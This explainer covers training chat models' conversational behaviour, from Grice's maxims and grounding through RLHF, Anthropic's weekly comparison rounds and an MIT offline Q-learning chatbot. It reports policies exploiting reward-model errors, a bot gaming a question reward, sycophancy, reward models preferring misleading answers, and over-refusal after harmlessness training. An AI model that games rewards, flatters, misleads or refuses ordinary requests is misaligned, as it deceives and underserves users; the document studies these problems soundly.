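# Alternatives to interactive reinforcement learning from human feedback for teaching conversational behaviour

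## Conversational norms and how models learn them from human feedback

A chat model is a language model trained to hold a conversation. It first learns to predict text, then learns how to converse in a later stage of training. The best-known method for that stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare replies to the same message, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which reply they will prefer, and reinforcement learning adjusts the chat model so that its replies score higher. In interactive RLHF, developers repeat this cycle by having people judge new replies from the current model and then updating both models. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, established this approach at OpenAI with InstructGPT, a family of models built on GPT-3.

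Interactive reinforcement learning from human feedback is expensive, and it teaches some good conversational habits badly, such as asking a clarifying question before answering. Researchers have therefore tried replacing parts of it with other training signals: written demonstrations, recorded conversations, a fixed set of comparisons, another model's judgements, simulated users, users' follow-up messages, or a written description of the character the model should have.

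### What a good conversation partner does

Suppose a user types, "Write something for my sister's wedding," and the assistant returns a four-minute speech with three alternative openings. The user then explains that they wanted a message for the card.

The philosopher Paul Grice described the expectations that such a reply fails to meet. He held that conversation is usually cooperative, and that each speaker should contribute what its purpose requires at that stage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* entry lists four categories of more specific maxims. Quantity means giving as much information as the exchange needs and no more, and a speech is far more than a card needs. Quality means trying to say what is true, but the reply describes a camping trip that never happened. Relation means being relevant, and a microphone has nothing to do with a card. Manner means being clear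 and orderly, so the user should not have to search through three openings for a usable line.

The maxims can conflict. A warm, specific message needs facts about the sister, and an assistant without them must either say less than the user hoped for or make something up. Critics also find the maxims vague, which is a practical problem for anyone training a model. How much information is "enough" depends on everything the two parties have said so far, so nobody can write a fixed rule for checking replies.

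Grice's maxims describe single contributions, but speakers and listeners also work together to make sure each contribution is understood. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, call this grounding and define it as the process by which they try to reach the mutual belief that the listener has understood well enough for current purposes. In one recorded exchange, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She says "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she then answers no. On Clark and Brennan's view, he had not succeeded in asking his question until she had cleared up what it was. People ground a contribution by acknowledging it ("right, the card"), by asking for clarification ("a speech, or a few words for the card?") and by repairing a misunderstanding afterwards ("I meant for the card"). They also try to keep their combined effort low, so as a rough rule,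 a question is worth asking if correcting a wrong guess would take more effort than the extra turn.

Chat assistants seem to guess a great deal at what users want. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label turns in logs from WildChat (a public collection of conversations with OpenAI models) and Microsoft's Bing Chat. Assistants asked for clarification in 2 percent of their turns and gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45 percent. The 2 percent figure alone is weak evidence of guessing, because people playing the assistant in a comparison dataset asked for clarification just as rarely. But those people over-answered in only 5 percent of turns, and their users had to reword or correct a request in about 7 percent of turns, compared with roughly a fifth in the chatbot logs. The tasks differed, so the comparison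 is loose. Misunderstandings also tended to follow one another. In WildChat, 12 percent of first user turns were attempts to fix a misunderstanding, and after such a turn the chance that the next would be another rose to 30 percent.

*Language Models in Dialogue* (Miehling, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) adds two maxims to Grice's four to cover talk between people and machines. Benevolence means that a reply should not be rude, insensitive or harmful, and should not go along with a harmful request. Transparency means that the assistant should make plain what it does not know, what it cannot do and what it is unwilling to discuss.

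### Why a pretrained model does not follow them

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text, most of it from the web. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model with only pretraining, was given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order and some facts about the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through RLHF and other later training, answered the same prompt in two sentences and stopped. The base model's output was consistent with its training, since web pages do run on like that. Ouyang and colleagues call the pretraining objective "misaligned" because predicting a web page is a different task from helping the person who typed the prompt.

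Models break conversational norms only partly because they don't know them. *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) showed models two replies to the same remark, such as one plain and one sarcastic, and asked them to explain what each speaker meant and why someone might choose one wording over the other. Base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters already scored about 6 out of 10, and models that had gone through preference training generally scored 8 or more. But a model can be good at explaining other people's conduct, which is what this test measures, and still answer the wedding request with a speech.

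### The RLHF loop, step by step

The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example replies token by token. For InstructGPT, a team of about 40 contractors wrote the examples, and the training set held about 13,000 prompts. SFT gets a model to answer and then stop. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains that SFT is limited because good examples are slow and costly to write, and because qualities such as tone have no single correct answer to copy. Someone who could not write a good wedding card may still see at once which of two is better.

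In the second step, the model writes several replies to each prompt and a labeller ranks them. Ouyang and colleagues gathered rankings on about 33,000 prompts, with four to nine replies each. Ranking nine replies yields 36 preference pairs, each with a chosen reply and a rejected one.

The model learns what the labellers prefer, including their mistakes. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. They had to infer what each user wanted and were told to skip prompts whose task was very unclear, which must have left fewer cases where a clarifying question is the best reply. Miehling and colleagues report that during the tuning of Google's LaMDA model, labellers often marked down "I don't know" as an answer when the model was asked about its favourite island. They were penalising the honest reply, since a language model has no favourite island.

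In the third step the developers fit the reward model, which takes a conversation and a reply and returns a single number. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))}}$$

Here $x$ is the conversation so far, $y_w$ the chosen reply, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $r(x,y)$ the score for reply $y$. The left-hand side is the predicted probability that a judge prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$. If the card message scores 1.2 and the speech 0.2, the difference is 1, and the formula gives $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73 percent. Scores of 5.2 and 4.2 would give the same result, because only the difference matters. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible. When tested on labellers whose choices were not used in training, InstructGPT's reward models gave the preferred reply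 the higher score about 70 percent of the time.

The last step is reinforcement learning. The chat model, now called the policy, writes replies to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of replies that scored well. The goal is to find the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

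The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, $\rho$ for the collection of prompts, and $\pi(\cdot \mid x)$ for the policy's probability distribution over replies to $x$. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model taken after SFT. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference model's. It is the average of $\log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x))$ over replies $y$ that the policy generates. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for this divergence.

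The KL penalty lowers the reward for replies that the policy has made more likely than they were under the reference model. If a reply has become ten times as likely, its log-ratio is about 2.3, so with $\beta$ at 0.1 the penalty is 0.23 and a reward of 1.2 falls to 0.97. The penalty is needed because the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for people. If longer replies tended to win the comparisons, a policy trained without the penalty could keep increasing its reward by padding its replies, which would violate the maxim of quantity.

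The method worked very well by its own measure, labellers' preferences. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the GPT-3 model of the same size 85 percent of the time, and they preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. But each training episode ends after the policy's first reply is rewarded, so the set-up misses any benefit that comes later in a conversation. A clarifying question helps only once the user has answered it, yet here it is judged against a finished answer before the user can respond.

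### What makes the loop expensive

Lambert describes RLHF as needing far more computing, data and time than SFT. These demands have three causes, and a developer can remove each one separately.

Interactive RLHF needs fresh human judgements. Developers have to hire, train and supervise labellers, and the labellers' judgements become outdated as the policy changes, because people who compared an early model's replies never saw the mistakes a later model makes.

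Interactive training can also involve fresh samples from the model. Replies are on-policy data if they come from the model being trained, and off-policy if they come from an older or different model. On-policy data show the policy's current faults, but the policy has to generate each reply token by token before training can use it. Offline training avoids this wait by using a fixed dataset, with no new samples or judgements during the run. Fresh samples and fresh judgements need not go together. Most of InstructGPT's human comparisons covered replies from SFT models, while its reinforcement learning step used new replies from the current policy, scored by the reward model.

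For the reinforcement learning step, Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits the size of each update to keep training stable. It needs four networks at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a network that estimates future reward. They kept the reward model to 6 billion parameters partly because training one with 175 billion could be unstable.

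Each alternative removes at least one of these requirements. Stopping after SFT on a fixed set of examples avoids all of them. Using a language model as the judge removes the need for human judgements and can leave the rest of the loop unchanged. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a loss that trains the policy directly on preference pairs, needs no reward model or reinforcement learning, and with a fixed dataset it needs no new samples or judgements either.

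### How chat behaviour is scored

Most comparisons of chat models use a win rate, the share of paired comparisons in which a judge prefers one model's reply to another's. The judge may be a paid labeller, as with InstructGPT, or a member of the public, as on Arena, a website where users compare replies from two anonymous models. Increasingly, the judge is another language model, because model judges are cheap and quick. In AlpacaEval, a widely used test of this kind, the tested model and a baseline model respond to the same fixed set of instructions, and a model judge compares their replies. Model judges tend to favour long replies, so AlpacaEval also reports a length-controlled win rate. It uses a regression to estimate how much the difference in length affects the judge's preference, then recalculates the win rate as if that difference were zero.

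Model judges can agree fairly well with human raters. Yu and colleagues compared theirs with human raters on pairwise choices and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.56 to 0.73, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Results can still change with the choice of judge, the prompt and the set-up.

Even a faithful judge measures conversational norms only indirectly, because a win rate combines accuracy, tone, length and everything else into one preference, usually that of someone other than the user. AlpacaEval's instructions are also single messages, so a model that asks a question there never gets a reply. There is evidence that a model can win more comparisons while getting worse at grounding. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) took transcripts of emotional support conversations between people, had models write the supporter's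 next message, and checked whether the models asked questions and gave acknowledgements where the human supporters had. SFT made no clear difference to how closely the models matched the supporters, and further training with DPO steadily worsened the match. In UltraFeedback, the preference dataset they used, 13.8 percent of the chosen replies contained a question, against 18.4 percent of the rejected ones. The judgements in that dataset came from a language model, but models trained on human preferences also grounded less after preference training. The models studied are small by today's standards, and the finding may not fully apply to current ones.

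Counting questions would not fix the measure. When the same researchers told GPT-3.5 to ask more questions, the share of its messages with a follow-up question rose from 11 to 42 percent, compared with 28 percent for the human supporters, but most of the questions still came in the wrong places.

A more direct test gives the user a hidden intention and checks whether the assistant finds it. In *One More Turn, Less Regret*, Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) did this with ambiguous requests and a simulated user. They awarded a point for the right interpretation and subtracted points for length and useless questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro found the intended meaning 84 percent of the time, in an average of 1.4 turns, and scored 0.66 overall. K2-Think V2 found it 74 percent of the time, but took about four turns and wrote so much that its overall score was −4.2. The researchers chose how heavily to penalise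 length, and a simulated user may be more or less patient than a real one.

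## Anthropic's weekly retraining on human comparisons: what it cost and what it missed

The clearest published account of interactive RLHF for conversation comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how paid workers chatted with language models, mostly of 52 billion parameters, and compared their replies. Anthropic retrained the models on these comparisons about once a week. This work and InstructGPT are both dated now, but few developers since have published as much about their human judges. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the RLHF book, calls the collection of such data one of the most opaque parts of the process.

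### How Anthropic collected comparisons

A worker asked the model in a chat window for help with any task that needed only text. At each of the model's turns, the worker saw two replies, marked which was more helpful and honest and by how much, and continued the conversation from the chosen one. A conversation usually produced about four comparisons. Anthropic dropped comparisons marked with the weakest level of preference and counted the rest equally.

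Anthropic's workers judged replies to their own messages. InstructGPT's labellers mostly ranked replies to prompts that customers had written, so they had to guess what the customer wanted. An Anthropic worker who received a clarifying question, such as "a speech, or a few words for the card?", would have known the answer and could have typed it in the next turn.

Anthropic largely let workers decide what "helpful" meant, but gave them guidance on replies that ask questions. A good reply could help directly or get information that would make it easier to help later. In one example, a user asks how to introduce a new dog to the family cat, and the assistant says they sound like cute pets and asks for a description. Anthropic told workers that this was friendly but indirect, because the assistant could start helping without the description. This is close to Clark and Brennan's idea that a question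 should save more effort than it takes.

Anthropic recruited judges through Mechanical Turk and Upwork, two online marketplaces for freelance work, and roughly 20 of them produced about 80 percent of its early data. It later gave its priority tasks to a regular group of around 30. The researchers chose this group by reading samples of their conversations, because they expected people who wrote well and asked interesting questions to judge well too. They did not select anyone for agreeing with other judges.

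In a second task, red-teaming, the workers tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the *more* harmful of the two. This made it easy to explore the model's weaknesses, but it kept moving conversations in a more harmful direction, so the data held few examples of a difficult conversation going well. At one stage many of the trained models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything sensitive, and recommended therapy to users who had expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised for harmlessness, which a model can achieve by refusing, and under-optimised for helpfulness. They partly solved the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, and recommended that other developers have workers choose the better reply in both tasks.

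### The weekly rounds

Anthropic gathered its comparisons in three batches, each from a better source of replies.

| Batch | Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A model trained to act as if it had a helpful-assistant prompt | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | Usually the best of 16 replies, as scored by a reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
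| Online | A succession of RLHF models | 22,000 | None |

The researchers called the first two batches the static data. The online batch took about five weeks. In each round they trained the best policy they could, had workers compare its replies, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained a new reward model and a new policy from scratch. They deployed several versions of the policy at once, because RLHF narrows the range of a model's replies and a single version would have given less varied data.

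Anthropic repeated the cycle because a reward model is least reliable on replies better than those it learned from. The base batch held few excellent replies, so a reward model trained on it had little basis for choosing between two of them. Later batches contained more excellent replies but were harder to judge. The final reward model agreed with the workers' choices 74 percent of the time on the base batch, 70 percent on the rejection-sampling batch and 67 percent on the online batch.

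Workers clearly preferred the online models to models trained on the static data alone. That comparison was not quite fair, since the online models had about 20 percent more data and better training settings. So Bai and colleagues ran a controlled test with two datasets of about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons each. One came entirely from the base batch, and the other drew equally on all three batches. With identical training settings, workers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

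This is good evidence that comparisons of better replies are more useful than comparisons of poor ones. It is weaker evidence about the weekly schedule, because half of the newer data in the mixture came from rejection sampling, which needs no reinforcement learning. The researchers also thought the workers had probably improved during the project, so the later labels may have been better for that reason too.

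### What human comparisons cost

RLHF took little compute compared with pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues measured compute in petaflop/s-days, each equal to a day's work for a machine doing a million billion calculations a second. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. For the largest InstructGPT model, SFT took 4.9 and reinforcement learning took 60, which is twelve times as much as SFT but under 2 percent of pretraining. The 33,000 prompts in the comparison data needed labels, unlike the 31,000 used for reinforcement learning. Most comparisons were judged by only one contractor each to save money.

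Human judgement is still expensive. Lambert's book puts the price of a human preference judgement at about $1 to more than $10, and that of a language model's judgement at less than $0.01. At these prices, 50,000 comparisons would cost about $50,000 to more than $500,000 from people, and less than $500 from a model. These sums exclude the cost of the staff who write the instructions, keep the models running for the workers and check the labels.

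Most developers buy human comparisons from specialist vendors, and the terms of sale add to the cost. Lambert describes a smaller contract as worth about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. At $10 each, that would buy 50,000 comparisons. The first weeks go to calibration, and buyers can expect to discard a larger share of the early batches. If a fifth of all the comparisons were unusable, each usable one would cost $12.50.

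Scheduling is also a problem. Vendors plan their workforce weeks or months ahead, so a team cannot simply postpone collection until its model is ready. The data should be visibly improving the model by the fourth or fifth week. If it isn't, the team has to keep paying for comparisons of replies from a model it does not trust. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on data that was never used to train a final model, and reports that many new teams skip human data altogether.

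### Noise, padding and flattery

Some of the comparison data that developers pay for is noise. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time, and a separate group who had supplied no training data agreed 77 percent of the time. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic agreed with their own workers on only about 63 percent of roughly 320 comparisons, where chance would give 50 percent. They suspected that this sample was poor, because their reward model also did worse on it than on the full test set.

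A simple calculation gives a sense of how much noise this is. Suppose that every comparison has one right answer and that each judge finds it with probability $p$, independently of the others. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

Agreement of 73 percent then means that each judge is right about 84 percent of the time, and agreement of 63 percent means about 75 percent. A majority vote of three of the less accurate judges would be right about 85 percent of the time, at three times the price. But questions of tone or length may have no right answer. Two people can want different things from the same reply, and a reward model trained on both people's preferences will learn a compromise that may suit neither.

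Reinforcement learning can also exploit the reward model's mistakes. To find when this begins, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a policy to score well on the first reward model and used the second as a check. The two scores rose together until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the policy's scores from the first model were consistently higher than those from the second, so part of the apparent progress was no longer real. Larger reward models were more robust to this. However, both halves came from the same workers, so the check would not detect any errors the workers shared.

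The same experiments showed how far a policy has to move to earn its reward. For much of training, the gain in reward was roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The researchers' explanation is that a small change to the policy, of size $\varepsilon$, raises the reward in proportion to $\varepsilon$ but the divergence in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$:

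$$\Delta r \approx a\,\varepsilon, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx b\,\varepsilon^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Delta r \propto \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}.$$

Doubling the gain therefore takes four times the divergence. Picking the best of several replies from the starting model follows a similar curve, which led Bai and colleagues to ask whether RLHF teaches new skills or mostly makes the model more likely to give replies it could already produce. If it mostly does the latter, cheaper ways of selecting good replies might have much of the same effect.

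Other faults come from tastes that judges share. Lambert names four: a preference for long replies, a preference for certain formatting, a tendency to be swayed by how a reply begins, and a liking for agreement and flattery. Length and formatting are among the easier ones to detect and correct. Anthropic's researchers capped their policy's replies at 128 tokens, or roughly a hundred words, which left little room for padding. InstructGPT did pad its replies; when someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it answered that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspected this happened because they had instructed labellers to reward humility.

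Sycophancy, agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of the truth, is harder to remove. Lambert attributes it to human weaknesses that developers rarely think to mention in their instructions. Anthropic's set-up seems prone to it, because workers stated an opinion and then judged the replies to it. Having someone else judge the replies would remove that personal stake, but the new judge would have to guess what the writer wanted, and the conversation could no longer continue in real time. Ordinary users' ratings carry the same risk, as OpenAI found with a flattering ChatGPT update that it withdrew in April 2025.

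The closest evidence from Bai and colleagues concerns honesty. They told workers that "lying isn't helpful", yet workers often preferred replies with broken web links. On a separate test of honesty and helpfulness, the reward model was confidently wrong three times, each time scoring a polished but misleading answer above an admission of ignorance.

People miss many errors in fluent text. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot in which 21 people each read three AI recommendations, one of which broke a requirement in the brief and another of which contradicted its own source. Six noticed the broken requirement and one noticed the factual error. They were not trained labellers, but they had only three recommendations to read.

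### One reply at a time

Anthropic's workers held whole conversations, but the training broke these up into single replies. Each comparison recorded which of two replies looked better at that point in the conversation. In reinforcement learning, the policy received a conversation that other models had already conducted, wrote one reply and received a score for it. Bai and colleagues hoped to train later on several replies in a row, and noted that this would require another model to play the user.

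The reward model predicted larger gains than workers reported when they chatted with successive versions of the policy. Much of the gap arose because the policy had only ever added one reply to someone else's conversation in training, whereas with the workers it had to continue conversations that included its own earlier replies.

Clarifying questions suffer most from this arrangement because their benefits come later. Scoring whole conversations would not fully solve the problem. In emotional support, the benefit of an early clarification may appear only several turns later, and *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (2026) argues that a preference between two full dialogues does not show which decision made one of them better.

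### What preference training did to grounding

*Grounding Gaps* is the fullest test of how preference training affects grounding. In it, Shaikh and colleagues counted three acts. A clarification checks what the other person meant, as when a student says she is the leader of her class and the teacher asks, "Oh, like a head girl?" In a follow-up question, the speaker accepts what the other person said and asks for more, such as whether they are happy about a new job. An acknowledgement is a message that only signals understanding.

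The researchers took 100 conversations from each of three collections: emotional support, English lessons, and attempts to persuade someone to give to charity. GPT-3.5 wrote its own version of each message by the supporter, teacher or persuader. After checking GPT-4's labels against their own, the researchers used it to label the acts in both versions. The table gives the percentage of messages containing each act.

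| Act | Emotional support: model / people | English lessons: model / people | Persuasion: model / people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up question | 10.8 / 27.9 | 11.6 / 12.0 | 1.7 / 8.2 |
| Acknowledgement | 1.1 / 12.9 | 5.7 / 16.6 | 1.8 / 6.1 |
| Clarification | 0 / 3.1 | 0.6 / 3.8 | 0 / 0.3 |

On average, the model's messages were 77.5 percent less likely than people's to contain a follow-up question, an acknowledgement or a clarification. The exception was follow-up questions in English lessons, which the model asked nearly as often as the teachers but tended to ask at different moments. Across the three collections, agreement between the model and people, measured by Cohen's kappa, averaged about 0.11 for follow-ups and acknowledgements and almost zero for clarifications. Shaikh and colleagues found that agreement between people on the emotional support conversations was also only a little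 under 0.4, so there is often more than one reasonable place to ask.

The main experiment applied preference training (DPO) to Mistral 7B, a small open model, using comparisons judged by a language model. The share of messages with a follow-up question fell from 20 to 16 percent, but acknowledgements rose from 12 to 19 percent, and clarifications stayed below 1 percent. Agreement with the human supporters about when to use each act fell for all three. The final agreement scores before and after DPO have wide margins of error, so the downward trend across ten checkpoints during training is better evidence of the decline.

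Training on human preferences did no better than training on the preferences of AI judges. Shaikh and colleagues also examined some of the Archangel models, an openly released set trained with different methods. They chose those based on Llama 7B and three collections of human feedback, including Anthropic's. After PPO, the acts became 7 percent less frequent on average and agreement with people fell by 39 percent. After DPO, the falls were 12 and 42 percent. The damage was therefore not limited to DPO, and it occurred even though Anthropic had told its workers that a relevant question could be a good reply. The researchers think this happens because people who see only a single step can readily agree on accuracy, relevance and clarity, which favours a direct answer. However, the Archangel models learned from fixed data, so the study did not test whether weekly rounds of fresh comparisons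 would have avoided the problem.

Later work suggests that the problem outlasted those models. *Navigating Rifts*, the 2025 study of chat logs by Shaikh and colleagues, found that users asked about 16 times as many follow-up questions as assistants did. Nearly 11 percent of the WildChat sessions examined began with a user retrying a request from the previous half hour. Assistants now acknowledged too much, but this count included replies that open by repeating the request, which the earlier study had left out. An assistant can begin "I can help you write a speech" and still misunderstand what speech the user wants. The researchers also built a test from about 1,800 real requests, only some of which call for a question, and most leading models of the time did poorly on it.

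Assistants have since begun to ask clarifying questions more often, which can make users less likely to catch mistakes. In the main experiment of *Is That Clear?*, Zheng and colleagues gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock and having it fitted within a week. Half the participants first answered two clarifying questions from the assistant. Two of every three recommendations broke a stated requirement. People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they spent less time checking the recommendation and more often accepted it unchanged, including when it was wrong. They were especially likely to miss an error in the part of the decision that a question had covered.

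The recommendations in that group also matched people's preferences more closely, so the questions alone may not explain the effect. But if labellers respond the same way, rewarding models for asking questions would introduce a new bias, because a labeller who has just answered a question may rate the next response too generously.

### The case for the loop

Using many human labellers reduces only the errors that vary from person to person. The usual argument for human labels is that they are noisy but less systematically biased than a model's. When 30 people make different mistakes, many of the mistakes cancel out over thousands of comparisons, whereas a single model judge biased towards bullet points will apply that bias to every pair, and the policy will learn it. But most people trust confident prose and are impatient with questions, so a larger workforce would reproduce those biases.

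People also have an advantage when a quality is easy to recognise but hard to define, which is partly why Bai and colleagues chose to study conversation. A worker can tell that a condolence message sounds cold without being able to write a rule for warmth, and a developer without such a rule cannot easily check whether a model judge is applying the right one.

The other argument for weekly retraining is that workers compare replies from the current model. If last week's training has taught the model to recommend therapy for a bad day at work, this week's workers will see that reply and can vote against it. A dataset collected a year earlier may not contain it. Lambert regards comparisons of replies from the current family of models as particularly important, and points out that Meta collected preferences for Llama 2 in 14 stages. In 2025, Meta's researchers directly measured the gap between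 fixed and fresh training data.

Anthropic's controlled test is better evidence for using fresh replies than for using human judges, because both of its datasets contained human judgements and they differed in which models had written the replies. A developer could keep the fresh replies and have a model judge them, for at most a hundredth of the price of human judging.

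## An MIT chatbot trained offline on recorded conversations

In *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (2020), Jaques, Shen and colleagues, based mostly at MIT, recorded people's conversations with chatbots and trained new chatbots on those recordings alone. Anthropic, by contrast, kept its comparisons current two years later by having workers talk to its latest models. Jaques and colleagues wanted to prevent users from teaching a live bot harmful behaviour. Microsoft had withdrawn a chatbot within a day of its release in 2016 after it began praising Hitler. Offline training lets developers clean the data before training and test the bot before release.

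### The recorded conversations

The researchers trained more than 40 chatbots on film dialogue and casual conversation from Reddit, then put them online for people to talk to. The bots were tiny by today's standards; the main one had 76.6 million parameters and could use only five messages of context. The site recorded 46,061 exchanges, each made up of a user's message and a bot's reply. Removing profanity, one-character responses and invalid input left 45,179.

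Most of these replies came from bots very different from the one being trained, so the data were strongly off-policy, and the researchers called their method Way Off-Policy learning. The rewards came mainly from the text of the conversation, including what the user typed next, and nobody compared pairs of replies. The researchers chose this approach because they thought people show whether they are enjoying a conversation without being asked.

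### Why Q-learning overvalues replies it has never seen

The method builds on Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning. The state $s$ is the conversation so far, including any part of the reply already written. The action $a$ is the next token, chosen from a vocabulary of 20,000. The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is an estimate of all the future reward that will follow from choosing that token. During training, a network moves each estimate towards a target:

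$$Q(s,a) \;\leftarrow\; r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next state, and the maximum is the value of the best token available there. The discount $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. In principle, this can credit an early question with a user's later satisfaction, which RLHF on single replies cannot do. But Jaques and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.5, which halves a reward's weight with every further step, so rewards several turns away had almost no weight.

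The maximum is a problem when the data are fixed. The recorded conversations show only what followed the tokens that a bot chose, but the maximum covers all 20,000. If no bot used a token in a similar position, the network's estimate for it is a guess, and there are no data to correct it. The resulting error is called extrapolation error.

Taking the maximum also favours estimates that are too high. Suppose two tokens are each worth 0.5, and each estimate is equally likely to be 0.2 too high or 0.2 too low. The larger estimate will be 0.7 three times out of four, and will average 0.6. With ten such tokens it will almost always be 0.7. The inflated value then becomes part of the target for the previous step, so the error spreads backwards. Unlike an offline bot, a bot that was still talking to people would try the overrated token, get a poor response and lower its estimate.

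One of the study's rewards gave a reply 0.5 for containing a question word, such as "where", and another 0.5 for a question mark. The bot trained with plain Q-learning earned this reward with questions that a person couldn't answer. It responded to a greeting with a string of questions that ran to the maximum length, and later asked "where did you say to me?"

### Two remedies

The first remedy makes the estimates pessimistic. Dropout switches off random parts of a network, so repeated passes over the same input give different estimates. Jaques and colleagues ran five passes and kept the lowest. Suppose an unfamiliar token gets estimates of 0.9, 0.2, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.7, while a familiar one gets estimates between 0.45 and 0.55. The unfamiliar token has the higher average, but the familiar token ranks higher because its lowest estimate is 0.45 rather than 0.2.

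The other remedy is a KL penalty that keeps the bot close to an ordinary language model, which acts as the reference model. The policy $\pi$ now maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \frac{r_t}{c} + \log p(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

where $p$ is the reference model's probability for each token. Multiplying by $c$ gives the objective used in RLHF, with $c$ in the place of $\beta$. The researchers set $c$ to 2, so a full question reward of 1 was worth only 0.5, too little to pay for gibberish that the reference model considered very unlikely. They tested this penalty with ordinary Q-learning and with a variant, Ψ-learning, that replaces the hard maximum with a smoother function less prone to overestimation.

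Each training run took about 30 minutes on a single consumer graphics card, compared with about six hours for the original language model. Development still involved people, because the researchers chose the reward weights and stopping points by chatting with the bots themselves.

### Learning from laughter

Jaques and colleagues cite Grice's maxims as a reason to reward several qualities at once. They calculated about 30 possible rewards and checked which were higher for replies that users had voted up. Conversation length was not, and neither was how specific the bot's replies were. The final mixture had eight parts:

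| What the reward measured | Weight |
|---|---|
| Positive sentiment in the user's response | 0.10 |
| Laughter in the user's response, such as "ha" or "lol" | 0.10 |
| Similarity in meaning between the user's message and the bot's reply | 0.15 |
| Words shared by the two | 0.15 |
| Questions from the bot | 0.10 |
| Positive sentiment in the bot's reply | 0.10 |
| Little repetition within the bot's reply | 0.15 |
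| Little repetition across the conversation | 0.15 |

Training directly on the votes would have been simpler, but users voted too rarely to give a strong signal, even though the researchers had asked them to. A bot trained only on votes did not attract more upvotes than bots trained on other rewards. However, it had the third-highest overall rating of the eight bots trained on a single type of reward, and the differences among the top few were well within the margin of error, which weakens the case against using votes.

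### The untuned model won

For the main test, 80 people recruited through Mechanical Turk talked to the bots for at least six turns each and gave 600 ratings in all. They scored quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy from 1 to 7, so totals could range from 5 to 35. The last column of the table combines signs of positive reactions in users' messages, measured in standard deviations from the average.

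| Bot | Total rating | Diversity | User reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned language model | 16.03 | 4.05 | −0.04 |
| Q-learning with KL penalty | 12.18 | 2.65 | 0.10 |
| Ψ-learning with KL penalty | 11.30 | 2.30 | 0.25 |
| Earlier offline method (DBCQ) | 10.17 | 3.22 | −0.20 |
| Q-learning with dropout minimum only | 9.38 | 1.60 | −0.12 |
| Plain offline Q-learning | 8.70 | 1.15 | 0.01 |

The KL penalty clearly helped, while the dropout minimum alone made little difference to the total. But all the trained bots scored well below the language model they had started from, and the 95 percent confidence intervals for the best bot (±1.59) and the untuned model (±1.93) do not overlap. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a stronger language model, the untuned model again scored higher, at 18.59 compared with 14.67 for the best offline bot.

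So the paper's claim to a better offline reinforcement learning algorithm holds up, but its claim that the method is "viable for improving any existing generative dialog model" does not, at least if improvement means that people rate the bot more highly. The penalty may have helped mainly by limiting the damage done by the rest of the training, since an infinitely strong penalty would have left the untuned model unchanged, with its score of 16.03. Testing several penalty strengths would have helped to settle this.

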